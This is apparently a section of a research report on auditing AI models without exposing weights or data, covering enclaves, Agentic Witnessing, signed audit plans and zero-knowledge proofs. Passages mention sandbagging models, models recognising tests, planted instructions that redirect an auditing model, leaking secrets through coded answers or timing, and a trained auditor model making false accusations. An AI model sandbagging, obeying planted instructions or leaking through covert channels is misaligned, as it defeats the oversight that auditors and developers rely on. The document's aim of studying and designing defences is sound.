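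Google's description of the model as "frontier-class" is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model to 17 June 2025, fourteen months before the announcement, and Flash-Lite was a light model even then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) contains results for a successor from March. A small, ageing model was a sensible choice for a first attempt, since a leak would have done Google relatively little harm. But it also means that no developer has yet trusted an enclave with its most valuable weights for an outside test of this kind.

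Size is another difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 35 such GPUs to hold its 2.8 terabytes of weights, all within the protected boundary. Trask and colleagues say that clusters of this kind are their next step. According to the account of the GPT-2 test, the way GPUs in a cluster communicate could reveal something about a model's design.

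### Examining internal signals without handing over the weights

AVERI saw only Gemini's replies, so its access was black-box, though with better secrecy. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants to use enclaves to give auditors much deeper access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for outside evaluations that go beyond a model's replies. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* turns this into a design with an enclave, an interface to the model's internal signals, and controls on what may leave the enclave.

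The auditor's program uses the interface to run particular analyses and never reads the weights directly. The interface can record activations, alter them to test how the output changes, and calculate which changes to the input would affect the output most. In models that send each word to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, the interface can also show which experts handled which words.

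Activations can reveal a lot about a model, so the design also includes an egress limit, which caps how much information may leave the enclave. Suppose the limit is one gigabyte for the whole audit, and the model has 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each. Even an auditor who used the entire allowance to steal weights would get less than 0.14% of them.

The same limit would constrain an honest auditor. If each layer produces 6,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, one gigabyte holds a single layer's activations for about 83,000 tokens. That is less than a tenth of one of the long agent transcripts METR read at OpenAI. The auditor would do better to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions.

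A cap on output volume protects small secrets much less than large ones. The number of layers in a model, or the width of each one, takes only a few bytes to write down. A developer that wants to hide its architecture therefore needs rules about which results may leave the enclave, as well as how many.

According to the Pour Demain paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface is a concrete design that engineers still have to build and test. The paper proposes a pilot facility and analyzes three ways of deploying the system, each of which distributes trust differently among the parties.

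### Why inspection slows the enclave down

Pour Demain has since tried part of the design on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The test used vllm-lens, UK AISI's open-source tool for studying a model's internal signals. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) published the figures in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, whose enclaves hosted the test, so they have an interest in the result, though they report the unfavourable numbers too.

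The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time with the inspection tool attached, compared with the 5% to 7% it typically adds in ordinary use. For GLM-5.1, it added 33.4% with inspection and 6.7% without.

The difference comes from the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. To generate one token, a GPU carries out hundreds of operations. Normally, the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The inspection tool has to copy out activations as each layer runs, but a replayed sequence skips the code that does the copying. So the tool turns recording off, and the processor has to send the instructions one at a time. The enclave encrypts this traffic, which adds a small delay to each exchange. The GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed.

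McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two possible causes by timing the model with recording off and no inspection tool. The times below come from different runs than GLM-5.1's.

| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Time added by enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no inspection | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no inspection | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with inspection | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

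Turning off the recording accounts for almost all of the extra overhead. It also makes the model about three and a half times slower even without the enclave. An auditor inspecting a model in an enclave therefore waits nearly five times as long as an ordinary user without one, but most of the delay comes from the inspection software. Engineers could probably reduce the delay by turning off the recording only for the layers the auditor wants to see.

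### Whether the cost matters

Estimates of the performance loss in ordinary use vary. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses in the low single digits, in percentage terms, on correctly configured systems using the newer B200. Phala, which sells enclave computing, measured losses on the B300 of 13% to 22% for ordinary models and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models.

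Configuration probably explains part of the disagreement. Phala found that the relative penalty grows as GPUs get faster. The same software lost about 10% on a slower chip and about 26% on the B300, because the B300 is faster at everything except the encrypted transfer of data. If that continues, a figure measured on a 2023 chip will understate the penalty on the machines that run the next frontier models.

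The overhead would not make an audit unaffordable. If running the tests costs $10,000 without an enclave, an overhead of 5% adds $500 and one of 38% adds $3,800. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The overhead matters much more for Schnabl and colleagues' plan to serve customers from enclaves, because it would apply to every answer the company sells. For each $1 billion spent on serving a model, an overhead of 5% to 25% would add $50 million to $250 million.

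People's time is a more serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. A standard contract and a standard set of approved software would probably do more to close that gap than faster chips.

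### What an attested result leaves open

An attestation identifies the program that ran, but it cannot fix a bad test. If an auditor had run an ordinary benchmark in an enclave on Cedar, the sandbagging model from AISI's auditing game, Cedar would still have underperformed, and the enclave would have attached a genuine signature to the misleading score.

The auditor also needs a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the audit is meant to cover. A hash shows whether two files are identical, but if the weights are secret, the auditor has no other copy to compare. Schnabl and colleagues' method solves this for companies willing to serve customers from enclaves. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare the enclave's answers with those of the public service, which is impossible for an unreleased model.

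Even if the deployed model matches the audited one at first, changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need either a new audit each time or a rule about which changes are too small to require one. A commercial service also includes instructions, filters and tools that affect how the model behaves. The hashes cover these only if the developer loads them into the enclave as well.

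A developer could also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena and published the best score. An enclave would sign the best of 27 results just as it would sign the result of a single test. A public log of every audit, like the one in Schnabl and colleagues' design, would let readers see the other 26 results, as long as the developer could not leave any out.

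Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help in tests of very capable models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, its hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. This would need some form of continuous checking, because the procedure they describe measures each layer as it loads and would not detect later changes.

### What the auditor gains

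Enclaves can narrow the access gap by removing a developer's best reason for refusing. A government might put its questions about biological weapons into an enclave even if it would never send them to a company's servers, and a company that would never send out its weights might let an auditor study activations under a limit on outgoing data. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators will need such access because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their reasoning.

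The auditor still has to interpret the enclave's output. In the AuditBench experiments, the AI investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when it had a tool that pointed towards the hidden behaviour. An enclave would have protected the model's weights but would not have improved the investigator's reasoning.

In the Gemini pilot, this was manageable because the replies could leave the enclave and AVERI's staff could grade them. A developer is unlikely to release thousands of raw chains of thought or its training code on the same terms. The auditor would then have to run its own AI model inside the enclave, alongside the evidence, and the enclave would need room for both.

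## Putting the auditing model inside the enclave

An auditor who reads a company's secrets cannot forget them, so the company has to rely on a contract and the auditor's discretion. An AI model can instead read the files inside an enclave, answer an agreed question and then shut down without retaining what it read. The auditor learns the answer without seeing the files.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using a model as a trusted third party. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two people can find out which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Such methods need an exact mathematical description of the question. Nobody can write one for "Does this business handle its customers' data carelessly?", but a language model can read the business's code and give an opinion.

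To use a model for the wealth question, the two people would agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs (two whole numbers) and outputs ("first" or "second"). A regulator and a business could make the same kind of agreement. In Shumailov and colleagues' example, the prompt asks whether the business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers if someone broke in. The model can examine the code and the database but not change them, and it can answer only yes or no.

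The model must retain no data from one job to the next, and both sides must be able to check its inputs and outputs. An enclave helps with both, though erasing all data is difficult. Shumailov and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs do not protect data in their own memory the way a processor's enclave does, and do not guarantee that no data remains there after a job. Operators may have to isolate the machines and turn them off and on between jobs.

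The model must also be good enough to answer the question, and an enclave does not make it more capable. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old model, to check whether colourings of a thousand random networks were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It succeeded more often at writing a program to check the colouring. An auditing model should therefore probably leave exact checks to ordinary code and use its own judgment only for questions that code cannot answer.

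### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron's system, Agentic Witnessing, applies this idea to private files. An auditing model (the Auditor) runs inside an enclave and works for both the owner of the files (the Prover) and an outside questioner such as a regulator (the Verifier). The questioner also has an AI model, which breaks a broad question into narrow ones.

An audit runs as follows:

1. The owner computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes.
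2. The owner sets limits, for example 40 questions per session and 50 requests to see files per question.
3. The owner and the questioner check the enclave's attestation and connect to it.
4. The questioner sends a question. The auditing model lists, searches and reads the files through tools that the owner runs. If a file does not match its hash on the list, the audit stops.
5. The auditing model answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else.
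6. The owner and the enclave both sign a record of what happened.

The record is a chain of hashes. If *q* is the auditing model's latest request and *a* is the owner's response, the new hash is

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing any earlier request or response would change every later hash. The questioner gets a signed certificate for each answer, but no explanation. The model's reasoning and the full transcript go into an encrypted report that only the owner can open and could use, for example, to defend itself in court.

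The owner therefore cannot replace a file during the audit or later deny what it showed. But the list of hashes proves only that the files stayed the same, and the owner could leave out an incriminating folder before making the list. A better auditing model could not close this access gap. The owner also runs the search tool and could hide a file from the results. Rowstron notes that the enclave can detect this if the auditing model later opens the hidden file, but the model may never do so.

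An owner could also plant instructions in the files, such as a code comment telling the model to ignore errors. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, because a model that audits files has to read them. The deterrent is that the owner must plant the instructions before the audit begins, and the signed record then preserves the evidence. This deterrent is weaker than it looks because only the owner can read the transcript. A questioner who received a false all-clear would have little reason to suspect anything and might need a court order to find out. The questioner can ask the auditing model whether the files contain planted instructions, but a model that has already followed them may get that wrong too.

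### Local and remote modes

The auditing model can run inside the enclave (the local mode), or a program inside the enclave can send parts of the files to a frontier model on its developer's servers (the remote mode).

The local mode is more private, although whoever runs the machine might learn something from how long the processor takes on each step. The remote mode allows a more capable auditing model but weakens the attestation, which identifies only the program in the enclave and not the model on someone else's servers. The owner also supplies the account, so it can choose which company's model judges it.

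Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 in an enclave on eight GPUs. That model has over 90 times as many parameters as Llama-8B, Rowstron's example of a local model. An auditor with similar hardware could keep the files private without settling for a small model.

The questioner's own model can be as strong as the questioner likes, even in the local mode, because it sees only one-word answers. The capability gap then affects how well the evidence is read but not how well the questions are chosen. This helps because the investigator in the AuditBench experiments often failed to think of the right hypothesis. But even a strong investigator still has to work out what a company is doing from a few dozen true-or-false answers.

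### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. For each codebase, the questioner's model tried to answer five broad questions by sending narrower ones to the auditing model. Rowstron then repeated the test but gave the questioner the wrong paper, chosen at random from the same 21.

| Question | Answers with the right paper | With a wrong paper |
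|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Does the code seem complete, and has someone tested it? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

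The system rejected every mismatched paper. It also rejected some matched papers, and seems to have been right to do so. One repository lacked the operating system modifications that its paper described, and another contained little more than skeleton code.

A random wrong paper is an easy test, though, since its subject may have nothing to do with the code. Rowstron's audit of his own project was a harder test. A draft of his paper described limits on the number of questions before he had added those limits to the code, and the system detected that they were missing. A company whose code falls slightly short of its published promises would present a similar problem.

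When Rowstron swapped the paper, 18 of the 63 answers to the last three questions changed, even though those questions do not depend on the paper. For five codebases, the answer on whether the cryptography was correct switched between yes and no. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases and advises people to read the detailed verdict instead of relying on one word. A regulator who ran such an audit only once could easily get an answer that a second run would reverse.

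To check the verdicts, Rowstron gave the code, the papers and the system's answers to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with unrestricted access to the files. The tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, all on the last three questions. In one case the system had reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the tool found only standard libraries. In another the system had called the skeleton complete. The questioner's model had never seen any of this code and had to work out what it contained from one-word answers, which may explain some of the errors.

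This check is weaker than one by people or by an unrelated model. The system under test ran on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a Gemini tool was likely to miss some of the same things. The tool also compared its answers with the system's before reporting.

Rowstron ran the whole experiment with a frontier model in the remote mode, which gives away some of the secrets. His computer had no suitable enclave hardware, so he emulated the enclave and its attestation in software. That matters little for the quality of the answers, since an enclave does not change what a model concludes. The choice of mode matters far more, because he did not measure how accurate the local mode is. The nearest evidence on small models is discouraging, since the smallest judge in Gautam and colleagues' experiment was far too lenient.

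Audits were fast enough. Each took 20 to 85 minutes, and the system spent nearly all of that time waiting for the language model.

### How much 40 answers can reveal

A dishonest questioner could use the auditing model to extract secrets piece by piece, by asking whether the first digit of a password is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. The limit on questions is there to stop this. If a session allows *K* questions and each has one of *A* possible answers, the answers can reveal at most

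*K* × log₂(*A*) bits.

The answers to 40 questions with four possible answers each can reveal at most 40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a questioner could not reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key.

That is true of one session. A questioner who learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key would still have 176 left, too many to guess. But four sessions allow up to 320 bits, more than the key contains. To get two bits from each answer, the questioner would have to trick the auditing model into using "unsure" and "error" as code. Even with plain true-or-false questions, seven sessions would be enough. The limit protects a key only if the owner counts questions across all sessions, and across any questioners who might share what they learn.

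| Secret | Approximate size | Fewest sessions of 80 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A release date within the next year | 9 bits | 1 |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 bits | 4 |
| The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter | 22.4 trillion bits | 280 billion |

Any realistic limit keeps the weights safe, but a limit low enough to protect a release date would be too low to be useful, because nine true-or-false questions are enough to pick out one day in a year. For small secrets like this, the owner has to control what the questions are about. Rowstron suggests letting the owner approve each question before the auditing model sees it, but this would also show the owner what the questioner suspects.

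A limit of 40 questions can also be too low for an honest audit. Seven of the 21 audits in the experiment used more than 40 questions in total, and the longest used 54, which would allow 108 bits.

The bound counts only the answers, but the time an answer takes can also reveal information. In Rowstron's audit of his own code, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. If an attacker could make the delay depend on a secret and tell 16 different delays apart, each delay would reveal four bits, twice as many as the answer itself. Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. A session of 40 questions would then last more than 13 hours.

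### An agreed plan and a right of appeal

In another design from 2026, called an auditor in a box, the two sides agree in advance on a plan that specifies the model, the data each side will supply, every prompt and piece of code, and exactly what output may be released. Both sides sign the plan and encrypt their data for the enclave, which runs the plan and releases only the agreed output. A prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, using an open-weight model.

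The output can be limited to a single bit. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so even a model completely controlled by an attacker could release only one bit per run.

The design would suit a check that an auditor wants to repeat. Suppose an embedded evaluator spends some weeks at a company and decides that the important question is whether it trains models on its customers' private conversations. The evaluator turns the question into a plan that runs every week and reports yes or no. A year of reports would release 52 bits, less than one of Rowstron's sessions does. The evaluator would still need to return from time to time, because the answer covers only the data that the company feeds into the enclave. The company could stop supplying the right data or train on the conversations somewhere else.

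When the model raises a false alarm, the company can appeal by giving the enclave more context or proposing another question that would settle the matter. The model evaluates the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, so the company does not have to show its evidence to the auditor. A public log records successful and failed appeals, which makes it hard for a guilty company to keep rewording its evidence until the model accepts it. Because the company can appeal false alarms, the auditor can set the model to flag more.

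This is a sensible way to deal with false alarms, because it gives the work to the party with the most to gain from doing it. But the burden could be heavy. The weak model in the earlier example flagged 499 harmless records, and the company would have to answer for all of them. Some false accusations are also hard to disprove. To show that no training run used certain data, a company might have to put the data from every run into the enclave.

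Appeals cannot correct the opposite mistake, in which the weaker model overlooks a harmful record. No company will appeal against a clean result, and the auditor does not know the record exists.

OpenAI is already testing a similar arrangement with its customers. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across a customer's related conversations. The conversations stay in storage the customer controls or are encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can share more if it wants to appeal. In an audit of OpenAI, the company would be in its customers' position, and an outsider would receive the alerts.

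### Whether the auditing model should be open or closed

Both sides can test an open-weight model before they agree to use it. Open models are also better suited to enclaves because, as Shumailov and colleagues explain, full attestation requires the parties to share all the software involved, often including the model.

The audited company can exploit the same openness by running the auditing model on its own computers and adjusting its files until they pass. CAISI's automated search for new attacks on GLM-5.2 was a rehearsal of this kind, and a company could run one for as long as it liked. A signed plan makes the rehearsal easier because the company also knows the exact prompt. In Agentic Witnessing, the owner has to finalize its files before it sees the questions, so it can only guess what to prepare for. An auditor in a box could have the same protection if the company committed to the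 hashes of its files before the two sides settled the prompt.

A closed model is harder to rehearse against, but one side has to supply it, and the other may not trust it. A model from the auditor's side could leak information through its verdicts. Someone might have trained it to make a false accusation whenever it finds that the company uses a particular training method. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the auditor's side would have learned that the company uses the method. A model from the company's side could be lenient.

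A false all-clear is the more serious of these two risks, because limiting the model's output to one bit keeps any leak small but does not stop the model from giving a false answer. The limit protects the company even if it does not trust the model, so if only one side can trust the model, it should be the auditor.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the same principle to grant applications. It proposes that a funding agency keep its model and scoring rules secret, so that applicants cannot write for the model instead of doing good science. An enclave signs a record of which model, rules and application it used. An appeals board can then confirm that the agency used the declared model for every application, without revealing the model to applicants. Bicakci notes that this check does not show that the model judged well.

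The proposal also deals with planted instructions. Before the model reads an application, software strips out hidden text and flags anything that looks like an order to the model. The software records its changes, along with hashes of the original and cleaned versions. This filtering is easier for grant applications than for source code, because code contains legitimate comments and a developer's safety team may keep files of real attack prompts.

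Another possible answer to the dilemma is to let several closed models vote. Five companies in five countries might each supply one, and the enclave would release only the majority's verdict. Three of the five would have to collude to leak a secret or deliberately clear a guilty company.

Voting could also make up for some of the models' weakness. The weak model in the earlier example caught 60% of harmful records and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If five such models made unrelated mistakes, the majority would catch 68% of the harmful records and wrongly flag about 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 records, of which 20 are harmful, one model alone would flag about 12 harmful records and 499 harmless ones. The majority would flag about 14 harmful records and 12 harmless ones, few enough for people to check easily.

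Real models would do worse than this, because their mistakes overlap. Keeping the models closed is not a complete defence against rehearsal, since attacks developed on an open-weight model often work on closed ones. The vote would also need either an enclave with room for five models or five separate enclaves.

### Frontier models inside enclaves

If frontier developers offered confidential inference, an auditor would not have to choose between using a weaker model and giving up secrecy. By December 2026, OpenAI had begun testing confidential inference with customers.

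Sam Altman announced on 25 November that OpenAI was testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service lets a small group of business customers use OpenAI's most powerful models on isolated hardware, where prompts and replies stay encrypted during processing and OpenAI cannot read them. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, adds that the product is in alpha, the first round of testing, and has no price yet. Most auditors therefore cannot use it for now.

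Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, describes it as a high-level overview without software that anyone could deploy. Anthropic's current rules also require business customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If an auditor used one of these models to read another developer's records, a copy would be kept for a month. In September, Anthropic announced a scheme that puts this copy in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. 凤凰网 describes the scheme as a way to control storage and monitoring, which is different from hiding the text while the model reads it.

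Other companies' enclave services are less useful to an auditor. *OpenPcc* considers Apple's the most advanced, but it exists to run Apple's own AI features. Google has one called Private AI Compute, but outsiders can hardly verify Google's claims about it because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere offers its customers enclave protection and plans to publish the software that runs its models, so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log or leak data. An auditor needs that kind of openness, but Cohere's models are not among the strongest.

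The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. One company has now partly done so. Google has also shown that it can run a closed model this way, in a double-blind pilot that kept an evaluator's prompts inside an enclave with Gemini. Gemini was the audited system in that pilot, but the same arrangement would let it serve as the auditing model.

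A service like this would solve the problem for a hospital or a bank more easily than for a frontier developer. If Google sent its training records to an enclave at OpenAI, they would be on a rival's machines, and ANSSI does not trust enclaves to protect data from a hostile operator. OpenAI could instead send its model to Google. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains how a company can encrypt a closed model so that it opens only inside an enclave that has passed attestation. But OpenAI's weights would then be on Google's machines, which is the same risk in reverse and probably a worse one. A host that neither company controls would be the most promising compromise, if both were willing to trust it.

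*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two security breaches at smaller providers in November. One provider had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the other had a flaw in the software inside the enclave. The enclave hardware itself did not fail in either case. Volunteers had been reviewing the second provider's software for months and had noticed part of the problem. Miller reports that, apart from one audit in 2025, no professionals had audited the software these providers depend on. An auditor who plans to put a developer's secrets into such a service would first have to get the service itself audited.

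Enclaves also do not stop a provider's safeguards from blocking the work, as they did with Hugging Face's attack logs. A provider whose model ran in an enclave would find it even harder to make an exception, because it could not look at the material to see what the auditors were doing. Auditors would need to arrange permission in advance, along the lines OpenMined proposed.

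## Cryptographic proofs about hidden models and data

An enclave protects secrets only if its chip works as the manufacturer promises, whereas a cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The developer does the calculation on its own machines and attaches a proof that anyone can check. The security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Producing a proof is much slower than running the calculation in an enclave, and proofs work only for questions that can be expressed as an exact calculation.

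### Proving a hidden classifier's accuracy

Suppose a lender uses a secret classifier to predict which borrowers will default, and tells an auditor that it is right at least 95% of the time. The auditor has *n* = 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. If the classifier *h* predicts *h*(*x*) for a loan *x* with outcome *y*, its error rate is

(1/*n*) × (number of loans for which *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*).

The lender has to show that this is at most 0.05, or 50 wrong predictions, without revealing the classifier.

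The lender begins by publishing a commitment, a short string computed from the classifier's weights and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses against it. The lender cannot find different weights that fit the same string, so it can no longer change the classifier without the auditor noticing.

The auditor then sends the loans, and the lender returns a zero-knowledge proof that the committed classifier makes at most 50 errors on them. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) lists three properties of such a proof. An honest lender can always convince the auditor (completeness), a lender whose classifier makes more than 50 errors cannot (soundness), and the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true (zero knowledge).

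To make the proof, software turns the whole calculation into equations that use only addition and multiplication. Other operations need a workaround. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, handle division by having the prover supply the answer and show that it fits. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover also supplies a remainder *r* between 0 and 2*c* − 1 such that

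2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*.

For 17/5, which rounds to 3, the remainder is 9, because 34 + 5 = 10 × 3 + 9.

A large model produces billions of equations, too many for an auditor to check one by one, so the software combines them into two polynomials that are identical only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is about a million and the auditor compares the polynomials at a point picked at random from 2^124 possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most about 1 in 2^104. In practice, a hash of the prover's messages usually replaces the auditor's random choice, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

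In this procedure the lender sees the auditor's loans, which would be unacceptable if the loans were secret test questions. Secure multi-party computation can keep each side's material hidden from the other. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking shares and gives the other side one share of each. In arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 99, the auditor could split 7 into 52 and 55, and neither share alone would reveal the 7. The two sides calculate with the shares and combine them only at the end to learn whether the classifier passed. The lender would still need a commitment to its classifier, or it could enter a better one than it uses.

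Multi-party computation needs an enormous number of messages. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that using it to train a network with only eight layers, with protection against participants who cheat, might require up to five petabytes of communication and $450,000 in cloud fees.

### How ZKAudit works

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs instead. Their system, ZKAudit, covers the training data as well as the finished model:

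1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the examples, so the developer cannot manipulate the model by reordering them.
3. For each batch of examples, the developer proves that it calculated the changes to the weights correctly.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
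5. A user sends an audit function, which is a program that takes the data and weights and returns a result.
6. The developer runs the program and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The training examples and weights stay secret. The public learns the model's architecture, the number of training examples and the result of each audit. A developer can refuse an audit function that would reveal too much, such as one that prints the training data.

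Unlike Agentic Witnessing, ZKAudit can detect that a developer has left something out. A developer that secretly trained on an extra dataset could not produce valid ZKAudit proofs for the resulting weights, because the proofs must account for every change since the start of training. Training has to start from random weights or a public model. ZKAudit does not detect tampering that happened before the developer committed to the examples.

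The costs in 2024 were low, but so was the size of the models.

| Audit | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system rank an item lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points? | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain images similar to a copyright holder's? | Classifier trained on 1,020 flower pictures | $108 |
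| How would the recommendations differ if training had been different? | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

The first two rows differ in price because the audit relies on random samples. To estimate a share to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it needs

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With δ = 10%, that is about 600 samples for 5 percentage points and 15,000 for one, so five times the precision needs 25 times the samples.

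The copyright audit had to examine every training image, which cost about ten cents per image. At that rate, checking a billion training documents would cost $100 million.

### Larger models at lower cost

Proofs of inference, which show that a particular model produced a particular output, have improved the most. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system for language models, took 388 seconds to prove an output of Llama-2-7B. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still used models the size of GPT-2. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models.

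In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with academic collaborators and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, described a system that had generated proofs for replies from models with about 32 billion parameters.

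| System | Largest model in its main tests | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | — | Yes |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents | 19 seconds | No |

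Per parameter and token, Solberg found Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

The two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices between words and the point at which the model stopped. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, which built Sable, and so has an interest in the comparison.

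At Sable's price, proving 10,000 test replies of this length would occupy one GPU for almost eleven days and cost $640, a tiny fraction of what even a limited audit costs. Proving every answer a company sells would be far more expensive. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the computing needed to serve the same model normally, whereas an enclave typically adds a few percent. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends full proofs for occasional audits, and enclaves or random checks for continuous ones.

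Proofs of inference can stop a developer from giving auditors a substitute model. The developer commits to the audited model, then proves that replies to customers came from the committed model. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

### Proving the model that customers use

A proof needs exact arithmetic, but the result of an ordinary GPU calculation can change slightly with the order of its steps. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

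The audit covers the whole-number version of the model, so if the company serves customers a different version, the audited model is only closely related to the one they use. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave test had the same limitation because it used a compressed model.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proofs about the model as the company actually runs it. The system checks random parts of the calculation and allows for rounding. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, *k* random checks all miss it with probability

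(1 − σ)^*k*.

With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, the probability is 1 in 2^105. Song chose such a low probability because a dishonest provider could make a huge number of attempts and publish only the one that passed.

The weakness is that, at the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect more than half. But one altered sentence could matter a great deal to a safety auditor. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073.

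Proofs of training remain much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent policy analyses consider zero-knowledge proofs promising for verifying frontier training but currently impractical.

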